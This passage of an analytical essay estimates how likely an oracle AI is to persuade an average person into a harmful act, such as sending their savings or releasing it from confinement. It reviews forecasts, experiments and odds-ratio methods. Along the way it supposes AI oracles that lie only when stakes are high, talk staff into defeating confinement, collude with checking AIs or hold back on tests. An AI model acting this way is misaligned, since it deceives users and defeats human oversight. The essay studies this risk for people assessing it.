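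People already act on false answers from AIs that nobody designed to deceive them. A commenter on Rushing's essay mentions British police who banned Israeli fans from a football match and cited an earlier visit by the team, which an AI had made up. The answer looked like ordinary information, and someone used it without being persuaded to.

Trust also has limits. Rushing doubts that even a very powerful AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, but expects it to succeed with claims that are only slightly strange. Exploiting trust also works mainly when the harm is hidden. If the oracle told the teacher to give her pension to a stranger and explained that she would never get it back, she would probably wonder what had gone wrong with it after two years of good tax advice.

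A critic in the comments objects that calling this persuasion points to the wrong problem, because it is deference. The critic argues that human experts often have their own agendas and considerable influence over politicians, yet nobody would call them extremely persuasive. Rushing replies that an AI may not need to be very persuasive if it has earned people's trust and controls much of what they see.

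The label doesn't change what the teacher loses, but it does affect how much of the risk counts as a gain over a human persuader. She might trust an average person just as much if that person could type to her for two years and answer correctly as often. Few people could build such a record without help, so the oracle's advantage here comes mostly from knowledge. In a single conversation with a stranger, neither the oracle nor a human persuader has a record, although the oracle might benefit from the reputation of AI in general.

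### Second opinions

A person can guard against one bad answer from a trusted source by asking another source. This worked in the conspiracy experiments, where the researchers arranged the second opinion. Elsewhere, a second opinion helps only if the person asks for it, the second adviser spots the problem and the person then believes the warning. If these three steps happen 50%, 80% and 75% of the time, the check prevents 30% of the harm.

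Rushing doubts that a second AI would reliably spot or report an oracle's lie. It might share the oracle's goals, or never see the answer that mattered. Another copy of the same oracle would be an especially poor choice. Even if two AIs did argue in front of the user, the user might lose trust in both, stick with their favourite or dismiss the disagreement as a routine error. Researchers have proposed formal debates between AIs with a human judge, and Rushing thinks these could help in some cases but not all.

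Checking also takes time, and Rushing expects people who distrust their AI to fall behind competitors who trust theirs. This is a serious problem for a government or a company, but much less so for someone moving a pension, who loses little by waiting a week.

The calculation about records suggests that the week is best spent checking the answer that would do the most harm if it were false. Testing an oracle on easy questions would expose one that deceived at random, but not one that deceived only when a lot was at stake. The checker doesn't always need to know as much as the oracle. A regulator's list of licensed firms would expose a fake pension fund however highly the oracle recommended it, but not a genuine fund that the oracle expected to fail.

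## Forecasts people have made

Arguments about limits point in both directions, and the people who make them rarely give a probability. There are very few published forecasts of an oracle AI talking an average person into a harmful act. Forecasts of related events, such as AI becoming "superhuman" at persuasion or a company giving its own model a high risk rating, are more common and easy to mistake for answers to the original question.

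### One gatekeeper's estimate

The closest forecast comes from the anonymous gatekeeper who refused to release Tuxedage in September 2013. The gatekeeper afterwards gave an oracle a more than 99% chance of beating an average person, and gave Tuxedage a 90% chance. By these estimates, the oracle's advantage over a skilled human is only 9 or 10 percentage points, although the odds ratio is at least 11. Quoting the 99% alone would hide how often the gatekeeper expected a skilled human to succeed.

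The gatekeeper's 90% estimate is hard to believe, because Tuxedage had just lost to the gatekeeper and had no record against average people. If the gatekeeper overrated Tuxedage, their estimate for the oracle is probably too high as well, since they made both estimates after the same intense conversation.

Caplan claimed that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He gave no number, but his claim implies a probability close to zero. He and the gatekeeper could both be right, because the gatekeeper had in mind hours of conversation about an imaginary box, while Caplan was considering whether ten words could drive him to suicide.

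### Altman's order of events

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which had 3.7 million views.

He gave an order of events without a date or a probability, and he didn't say which humans the AI would have to beat, or at what. AI has clearly passed if the test is to beat an ordinary person at changing another ordinary person's opinion in a typed conversation, as it did in the 2026 comparison with laypeople and experts. Nobody has tested whether AI is better than a professional fraudster at getting people to hand over their savings.

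The order in Altman's forecast would matter for an oracle even if he never defined his terms. An AI that became highly persuasive before it became a reliable adviser wouldn't yet have a long record of good answers, so it would have to win people over with what it said in the conversation. The danger of people misplacing their trust in it because of its record would come later.

Two years later, Sam Altman's concern was less about deliberate persuasion. He told the economist Tyler Cowen that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025).

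Other forecasts set no deadline, so no number of unsuccessful AIs would count against them. A commenter on *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, the account of the Manifold wager, thinks it trivial that AI will eventually be vastly superhuman at persuasion, because it could learn everyone's secrets and fears and work out what would make each person give in.

### Barnes's three systems

Barnes was much more precise in *Risks from AI persuasion*. She defined three systems by what they would do to about half of their users, and gave a probability for each.

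| System | What about half of users would do | Barnes's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | Trust the AI above other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it might lie | 15% |
| Companion | Form an emotional bond over some months with an AI that influences their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | Prefer its advice to their friends' on questions they can't check, and let it filter their information | 30% |

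The percentages are estimates of the chance that such a system would become technically possible, with about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could plan across different kinds of work over months. They are not success rates. Barnes called them "very made-up" and expected to change them with more thought.

The condition about timing makes the 15% difficult to interpret. Someone who thought such a persuader was 60% likely to be possible, and 25% likely to arrive a year early if it was, would answer 15%. Someone who put those probabilities at 20% and 75% would give the same answer, despite thinking strong persuasion only a third as likely to be possible.

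Multiplying the 15% by the one-half in the definition would also not give the chance that an AI could persuade a typical person. The 15% excludes every case in which strong persuasion arrives at the same time as long-term planning or after it. Trusting a source for a few days is not the same as acting against one's interests. Barnes's persuader also has advantages that a text-only oracle lacks, including a lifelike avatar, fake videos and as much time as the person is willing to give.

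Her base rate for changing minds was the roughly 5% of Americans who switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. She took this as a sign that short exposure to persuasive material rarely changes people's politics. But she thought such effects had stayed small because human time for personal conversation is scarce, so AI might come to influence people as much as an opinionated spouse does.

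No experiment has yet tested her three systems as she defined them, but some of her reasoning can be checked. She expected the basic technology, including skilled conversation, to be well developed within about five years. The 2025 romance-scam experiment suggests she was right at least about conversation. She also argued that persuasion needs planning over minutes or hours, which should be easier to train than planning over years. The AIs that outdid the debaters needed about 15 minutes, which is within that range.

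Her guess about how AI would persuade people has held up less well. She thought it would rely mostly on standard tactics, rhetorical flourish, and displays of shared identity and sympathy, and less on careful argument. The debater experiments suggest that facts matter more, but given the petition results, she may still be right about what gets people to act.

One commenter on her essay thought we shouldn't expect even the assistant within five years. The commenter described a duller but still dangerous world in which AI made propaganda twice as effective by 2026 and censorship a hundred times cheaper, without any impressive chatbots. Impressive chatbots did arrive, but nobody knows whether propaganda has become twice as effective, because there is no reliable figure for how effective it was in 2020.

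### The rating that OpenAI stopped giving

The forecast with the most participants concerned OpenAI's assessment of its own models. Under a 2023 framework, OpenAI rated each model from Low to Critical on four kinds of risk, including persuasion. It reserved Critical for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. That level is close to the question about an oracle, but forecasters considered the level below it.

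*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 respondents that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents estimated the probability that, by the end of 2025, OpenAI would report a model rated High for persuasion before any safety measures. The baseline model, o1-preview, was rated Medium. The median estimate was 40%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

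A few people also answered the question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The estimate for *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) was 52% when 11 people had answered, and at another point it was 15%. In February 2025, a Harvard student group posted its own copy of the question, which Metaculus closed after eight days at 41%, with ten forecasters. The range shown beside that figure runs from 27.5% to 80%, so the forecasters disagreed a good deal.

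These forecasts can't be scored, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through other measures, including rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Binksmith and colleagues announced that the question would resolve as ambiguous, and Epoch AI lists the outcome as not applicable.

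On the survey's other three risk questions, respondents gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's cybersecurity rating would rise, 65% for its rating of models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. If the forecasts had been accurate and the events independent, the chance of all three happening would have been only about 12%. That is a reason to think 40% was too low for persuasion as well, but a weak one, because one strong model can raise several ratings at once and skill at coding may improve faster than skill at persuading.

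A High rating would have been an imperfect measure of persuasive ability, because it also required OpenAI to test the model properly and publish the result. A forecaster who put the chance of a persuasive enough model at 60%, of proper testing at 80% and of publication at 85% would have answered 41%, despite believing that such a model was more likely than not. Some respondents did expect companies to hold back bad news about dangerous abilities, at least in cybersecurity. The 2026 experiments can't settle whether a model deserved a High rating, because they compare AI with debaters and canvassers, and OpenAI's raters might have drawn the line somewhere else.

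The respondents weren't typical forecasters either. They came mainly through the organisers' newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their high expectations didn't always make their forecasts too high, since they underestimated the combined revenue of three leading AI companies by almost half.

### Forecasts about trust

An oracle that people trust may not need to be eloquent, so forecasts about trust are relevant too. Traders on Manifold's *Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best"* are forecasting when people will regularly believe an AI's answer even when it seems unreasonable, which the question's creator plans to judge mostly on "vibes". They put the chance at 22% by the start of 2026, 34% by 2027, 60% by 2028, 67% by 2029 and 80% by 2030. These figures imply a 26% chance that the change comes during 2027 but only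 a 7% chance that it comes during 2028. There is no obvious reason for this difference, and with five traders it is probably noise.

The quiz takers grew wary of Claude, which is some reason to expect people to trust an AI less than the traders predict, at least when people can see its mistakes. The Manifold question is about answers that seem unreasonable, so the traders are forecasting whether people will stop reacting as those quiz takers did.

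Rushing's forecast in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* is that a powerful AI could get most people to do something "slightly crazy" that they would not normally consider. He gives no figure, but "most" means more than half. He assumes that AI does every remote job better than people and speeds up AI research a hundredfold, and that nobody has taken precautions. He has run role-playing exercises based on this scenario, and says most players underestimate how persuasive such an AI would be. The exercises can't show whether he is right, because the people taking part decide how persuasive the AI is.

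### Different events and real disagreements

A forecast helps estimate the risk from an oracle if it defines the event, can eventually be checked, specifies which human the AI must beat, and starts from how often the event already happens. None of these forecasts meets all four conditions.

| Forecast | Defined event | Can be checked | Human comparator | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper, 2013 | Release in a game | Only with a real oracle | Tuxedage, at 90% | None |
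| Barnes, 2021 | Yes | Yes, with experiments and hindsight | A charismatic partner, or friends | Party switching, about 5% in six years |
| Altman, 2023 | No | No | "Superhuman", without saying which humans | None |
| OpenAI rating, 2024–25 | Left to OpenAI | No longer | Left to OpenAI | Starting rating only |
| Manifold on trust | Loosely | By the author's impression | None | None |
| Rushing, 2026 | By example | Hardly | None | None |

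Most of the apparent disagreement comes from forecasting different events. Someone could consistently accept both Barnes's 15% and the gatekeeper's 99%, since Barnes was estimating the chance that a technology arrives early and the gatekeeper was estimating the chance that it works once it exists. Rushing and Caplan don't contradict each other either, because Rushing expects people to follow bad advice that looks good, and Caplan was talking about a man who knows he is being asked to die.

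Forecasters disagree to some extent even about the same event. The Harvard group's ten forecasters read identical wording in the same week and still differed widely, though they may have been disagreeing about OpenAI's reporting as much as about persuasion. Barnes and her commenter had the same assistant in mind. She gave it a 30% chance of becoming possible early enough, and the commenter didn't expect to see it within five years. Those two views could be compatible, since a system can be possible for years before anyone builds it or half the public relies on it.

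None of these forecasters gave a number for a single typed conversation and a severe loss that the target understands, so we can't say how far apart their estimates would be. An expert panel could find out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey that collects probabilities from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records. Its organisers could ask each group how many of 1,000 randomly chosen adults would transfer $500 to a stranger after two hours of typing with an AI, and how many would do so if an average person were typing instead. Forecasters have left out the second number, and we could use fraud figures to check whether it is plausible before anyone builds the oracle.

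## Building an estimate step by step

Forecasters tend to give one number for AI persuasion without explaining how they reached it. Building the estimate in five steps shows which inputs are measured and which are guessed, and helps people see where they disagree. The steps are to define the event, choose a baseline rate, apply a measured gain, allow for untested methods, and decide whether the estimate covers one person or many. The inputs in the worked example are illustrative, so its results are not a forecast.

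### The event and the baseline rate

Suppose an adult drawn at random has agreed to chat by text for an hour with an AI that is identified as one and knows nothing about them. The quantity to estimate is the probability that this person sends most of their savings to an account the AI names. The AI is trying to bring this about, may lie about what will happen to the money, and gets only one conversation. For comparison, an average adult attempts the same thing through the same channel. These details are best written down before looking at any evidence. Most experiments have measured agreement, so it is easy to drift from estimating whether the person "sends their savings" to estimating whether they "agree that it would be sensible".

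We assume that the human persuader succeeds 1% of the time, to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. This is higher than our earlier judgement of 0.005% to 0.3% for severe acts, which was based on fraud reports and similar evidence.

Someone who estimates how persuasive a superintelligence could be without starting from a baseline has little reason to answer 5% rather than 95%. Even people who know a base rate may not use it. In *Milgram shock-study imaginal replication* (Mazzocco and Reitler, 2025), 414 adults read a first-person account of Milgram's experiment and predicted what people would do. Half had first learned that 65% of participants obeyed to the end, but the 414 adults together predicted much less obedience. This only hints that people discount a rate they have just read, because the uninformed half could have pulled the group's predictions down.

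### Carrying a measured gain over to the act

AI's 8.2-point lead over random laypeople in the debater experiments can't simply be added to the 1% baseline to get 9.2%, because the lead is a distance along an opinion scale and the baseline is a percentage of people. The method still fails when both figures are percentages of people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among people who initially opposed a stance, AI won over 16.5 percentage points more than human persuaders did, and adding that to the baseline gives 17.5%.

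Addition also gives the same boost however much the person would lose. If only one person in 10,000 would hand their savings to a human, adding 8.2 points implies that about 8% would hand them to an AI, an 800-fold increase.

Multiplying the baseline by a ratio avoids this. AI moved opinion by 12.9 points and the laypeople by 4.7, a ratio of about 2.7, so a 1% baseline becomes 2.7%. But for a minor act with a 40% baseline, the same calculation gives 110%. In *Mindel C. Sheps*, Huitfeldt (2022) notes that impossible predictions like this are one reason statisticians have been uneasy about risk ratios. Another is that the prediction changes if one counts the people who escape an outcome instead of those who suffer it.

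Comparing odds solves both problems. AI persuaded 48% of initial opponents and the human groups persuaded 24% to 34%, so AI's odds of success were 1.79 to 2.92 times theirs. A 1% baseline has odds of 1/99, or 0.0101. Multiplying this by 2.92 gives 0.0295, which converts back to a probability of 2.9%. Using 1.79 instead gives 1.8%. Laypeople moved opinion least, so they probably persuaded close to 24%, and the higher ratio is the better guess for comparing AI with an average human.

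Another, less familiar scale compares how many people escape the outcome. The biostatistician Mindel Sheps argued in 1958 that researchers should use it when a treatment raises a risk, and *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) defends this approach. The least successful human persuaders left 76% of opponents unconvinced and the AI left 52%, which is 32% fewer. If an AI also persuaded 32% of the 99% who would refuse to give a human their savings, its overall success rate would be about 32%. The same calculation using the most successful human group gives 22%.

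| How to carry the gain over | Measured input | From a 1% baseline | From a 40% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the lead in opinion points | 8.2 points | 9.2% | 48% |
| Multiply by the ratio of effects | 2.7 | 2.7% | 110% (impossible) |
| Multiply the odds | 1.8 to 2.9 | 1.8% to 2.9% | 54% to 66% |
| Win over a fixed share of refusers | 21% to 32% | 22% to 32% | 53% to 59% |

With a 40% baseline, the three methods that give possible answers differ by less than 20 percentage points, but with a 1% baseline, the highest answer is nearly twenty times the lowest, although every figure comes from the same experiments. The choice of scale therefore matters most for the rare, severe acts that nobody has tested.

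To choose a scale, we need some idea of how the effect works. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, use Russian roulette as an example of a case that suits Sheps's scale. One bullet in six chambers kills a sixth of the players who would otherwise have lived, however ill they already were. Huitfeldt and colleagues give another example, severe allergic reactions to penicillin. In both cases, a person's vulnerability to the treatment is unrelated to their other risks.

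This model assumes that people whom only an AI can persuade are as common when their savings are at stake as when the subject is pensions policy. That is very hard to believe, because a few extra facts may move someone from 45 to 55 on an opinion scale, but people should be more reluctant to act the more they could lose. The 22% to 32% range is therefore much too high for this event.

*The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, a 2016 paper, points out that nobody has proposed a general biological mechanism that would keep a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio constant from one population to another. Still, one of them sometimes does stay constant. In data that Colnet and colleagues reanalyse, treatment for high blood pressure cut the risk of stroke to 0.6 times its untreated level both in patients whose risk was about 20% and in patients whose risk was 1.5%. The risk fell by 8 percentage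 points in the first group and by 0.6 points in the second, where subtracting 8 points would have given a negative risk.

That doctor would have had an easier task, because the outcome was a stroke in both groups. Using an effect on opinions to predict what people will do with their savings is more like using a drug's effect on headaches to predict its effect on strokes. The petition experiments found no reliable link between how much a strategy changed opinion and how many signatures it won. The odds ratio is the most sensible choice here because it always gives a possible probability and accounts for a low baseline, but applying it to a severe act is still an assumption.

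Odds ratios from experiments that measured what people did provide a check on the 2.9% estimate. The odds ratio was about 1.5 in the quiz where Claude argued for wrong answers and about 3.9 in the simulated romance scam. From a 1% baseline, these give 1.5% and 3.8%, on either side of the estimate. But the interval for the romance scam ran from roughly 1 to 15, and an odds ratio of 15 would give 13%. None of the participants lost much either, so the true odds ratio when savings are at stake could be lower or higher than any of these.

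### Allowing for an unknown method

The 2.9% describes an AI about as persuasive as the ones researchers have tested. A much stronger oracle might have a method that nobody has tried. Let w be the probability that it has one that works on half of typical people. The estimate is then an average of the two possibilities:

P = (1 − w) × 2.9% + w × 50%

| w | Baseline 1% | Baseline 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
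| 0 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| 30% | 17% | 15% |

At w = 10%, the unknown method contributes 5 of the 7.6 percentage points, so cutting the baseline to a twentieth of its value lowers the estimate only to 5.1%. Two people who agree on every experiment can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of five if one sets w at 1% and the other at 30%.

The baseline still greatly affects how the gain is described. At w = 10%, the oracle's lead over the human persuader is 6.6 points with the higher baseline and 5.1 with the lower one, but its success rate is about 8 times the human's with the higher baseline and about 100 times with the lower one. Colnet and colleagues cite studies in which the choice of scale affected how likely doctors were to treat a patient, so reports of the gain should give both the oracle's and the human's success rates.

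The 50% success rate is also an assumption. A 20% chance of a method that works on a quarter of people would give 7.3%, almost the same as a 10% chance of one that works on half. An oracle could also be a "far better" persuader than a human without having a method that works on half of people. If a human succeeds 1% of the time, an oracle with ten times the human's odds would succeed only 9% of the time, and reaching 50% would require 99 times the odds.

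### What should set the weight

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the same kind of average to deal with errors in risk assessments. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

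The next step is to estimate how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests allowing something like a one in 100 or one in 10 chance that the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, was wrong.

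The argument that an oracle will do only about as well as today's models is weaker than a physicist's calculation, so its chance of being wrong should be well above 10%. But w is smaller than that chance, because many of the ways the argument could fail would leave the oracle far short of 50%. The argument could even overestimate the oracle, if AI's lead in changing opinions disappears when savings are at stake. Suppose the argument has a 40% chance of being wrong and, if it is wrong, there is a 10% chance that the oracle reaches 50%. Then w is 4% and the estimate is 4.8%. Both inputs are guesses, but they are easier to argue about separately than w as a whole.

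In some experiments most people comply, which is a reason not to set w at zero. Well over half of Milgram's participants obeyed in the standard version of his experiment. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019), an experimenter asked 103 students to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room, and 100 did. In a further experiment, telling students that they could refuse did not significantly reduce compliance.

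These results show that the right situation can get most people to do something they would expect to refuse. But the experimenter was in the room, had a university's backing, and returned the phone within seconds. In Milgram's experiment, full obedience fell to 22.5% when the orders came by telephone. A high w would be justified only if an oracle could create the same pressure with typed words alone.

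Vision research provides weaker evidence. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes experiments with pictures that a computer had altered slightly to mislead artificial neural networks. People saw two nearly identical versions of a picture and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. The alterations biased their choices, so at least some of what misleads a network also affects people. But the researchers designed the task so that nothing else in the pictures could guide the choice, whereas a person asked for their savings has a strong reason to refuse. These results should therefore raise w very little.

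The best evidence would be a direct test, which could be small because a method that works on half of people would show up within a few attempts. Telling a 1% success rate from a 2% one, by contrast, takes thousands of people. Suppose w, the probability that a particular system has such a method, is 10%, and the system tries to persuade five randomly chosen people, with the experimenters cancelling any transfer. If all five refuse, w falls to 0.4%, because that would happen only 3% of the time if the method existed and 86% of the time if it didn't. If the first person gives in, w rises to 66%. A failed test would be weak evidence about a later, more capable system, and the tested system might also have held back on purpose.

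Until someone runs such a test, w will be a matter of opinion, and one way to set it is to combine several people's estimates. If three advisers say 1%, 10% and 30%, the ordinary average is about 13.7%, which gives a final estimate of 9.3%. Another method multiplies the three odds together, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. This gives a w of 7.3% and a final estimate of 6.3%. Extreme confidence affects the second method much more. If the first adviser had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the ordinary average would still be about 13%, but the odds method would give 1.7%. It therefore makes sense to use odds only if that adviser has a good reason for being so sure. Neither method works if the advisers are estimating the probability of different events.

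An estimate this uncertain can still inform a decision, though some readers will call it worthless. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection about AI risk by pointing out that risk managers often have only imprecise and contested probabilities, and that doing nothing is also a choice. An operator who lets staff talk to an oracle is already acting as if w were low enough. If the operator would accept a 5% risk for each person and trusts the 2.9%, the decision makes sense only if w is below about 4.5%. Judging whether w is above or below 4.5% is easier than finding its exact value.

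### One person or at least one of many

The estimate so far is for one typical person. An organisation may instead want to know the chance that at least one of its staff gives in, since one release can be enough to defeat confinement. If the AI makes independent attempts on 100 different people, each with a 2.9% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.971^100, or about 95%.

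Independence is a strong assumption when the same oracle makes every attempt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its approach works on 29% of people and a 90% chance that it works on nobody. Each person's chance is still 2.9%, and the average number of successes among 100 people is still 2.9. But the chance of at least one success is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that all 100 people refuse. If all 100 would respond identically, the chance of at least one success would be 2.9%. For a given average rate, this kind of shared uncertainty can only lower that chance.

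People can also influence one another. Someone who has given in might vouch for the oracle to a colleague, and someone who has refused might warn the whole office. These effects could raise or lower the average rate itself.

The unknown method is the same kind of shared uncertainty, because the oracle either has it or doesn't. The chance of at least one success among ten people is 25% without the method and 99.9% with it. With w at 10%, weighting these by 90% and 10% gives the correct estimate of 33%. Treating the ten people as independent at the average success rate of 7.6% gives 55%, which is too high.

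*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how large this error can become. In its example, the chance of intelligent life arising around a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations and would almost never be empty. When the factors varied across their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time. The average number of civilisations was the same, but a few low factors could make life rare around every star at once. Estimating the chance of at least one case among many stars or people therefore requires the whole range of possible rates, although the average is enough for a single star or person.

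### Common errors

An average effect doesn't show that AI can persuade everyone, though people often read it that way. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their targets into 49 overlapping subgroups by features such as age and politics, and AI had a statistically significant lead over humans in 45 of them. A lead in a subgroup means only that AI did better there on average. Of the people who began by opposing a stance, 52% still didn't support it after talking to an AI.

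Another error is to judge the risk by how sure one is of refusing. Almost all the students in the phone experiment complied, but when Sommers and Bohns asked others to imagine the same request, most said they would refuse. *It's Time to Reconsider Consent Searches*, in Criminal Legal News, reports that 86% of one group and 88% of another thought a reasonable person would refuse. Mazzocco and Reitler's participants likewise expected to disobey more than the average person would. It is hard to feel the pressure of a situation in advance, so confidence that one would refuse should barely lower an estimate.

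People can misjudge their influence in either direction, so we shouldn't automatically raise every estimate. Bohns's *Underestimating our unethical influence* found that students who tried to get others to tell a white lie or commit a small act of vandalism underestimated their own influence. Tuxedage overestimated his when he gave himself a 90% chance against a gatekeeper who then refused him. People also assume that others are like themselves. In a study described in an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, game show contestants who knew the answer to a trivia question overestimated how many of the studio audience knew it too. Someone who has felt close to giving in may similarly overestimate how many others would. Counted rates are therefore a better starting point than a person's sense of their own influence or of how close they came to giving in.

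Fiction and vivid cases can mislead because of how they are created or found. A novelist decides whether the machine's speech works, so a scene where it works is no evidence about real people. A true story is evidence that something can happen, but its effect on w depends on how we found it. One success in a test announced beforehand would raise w from 10% to 66%. A success found by searching the records of millions of conversations should hardly change w, because such a large search would probably find one even if each conversation had only a tiny chance of success.

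The last common error is to count one argument several times. Suppose a good argument for a strong unknown method doubles the odds that one exists, so that w rises from 10% to 18%. A reader who meets the argument in an essay, a podcast and a forum thread, and doubles the odds each time, ends up at 47%. The same error can make a low estimate look safer than it is. Ord and colleagues point out that a further argument reduces the chance of an undetected flaw if it is independent of the first. But three sceptics who all rely on the small effects of political advertising could all be wrong for the same reason.

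Double counting can also happen between steps. The measured gain already includes the effects of AI's speed and supply of facts, so they are not further reasons to raise w. If the channel limits the oracle to a human pace, the gain should be smaller than 2.9, which comes from conversations in which AI wrote at full speed.
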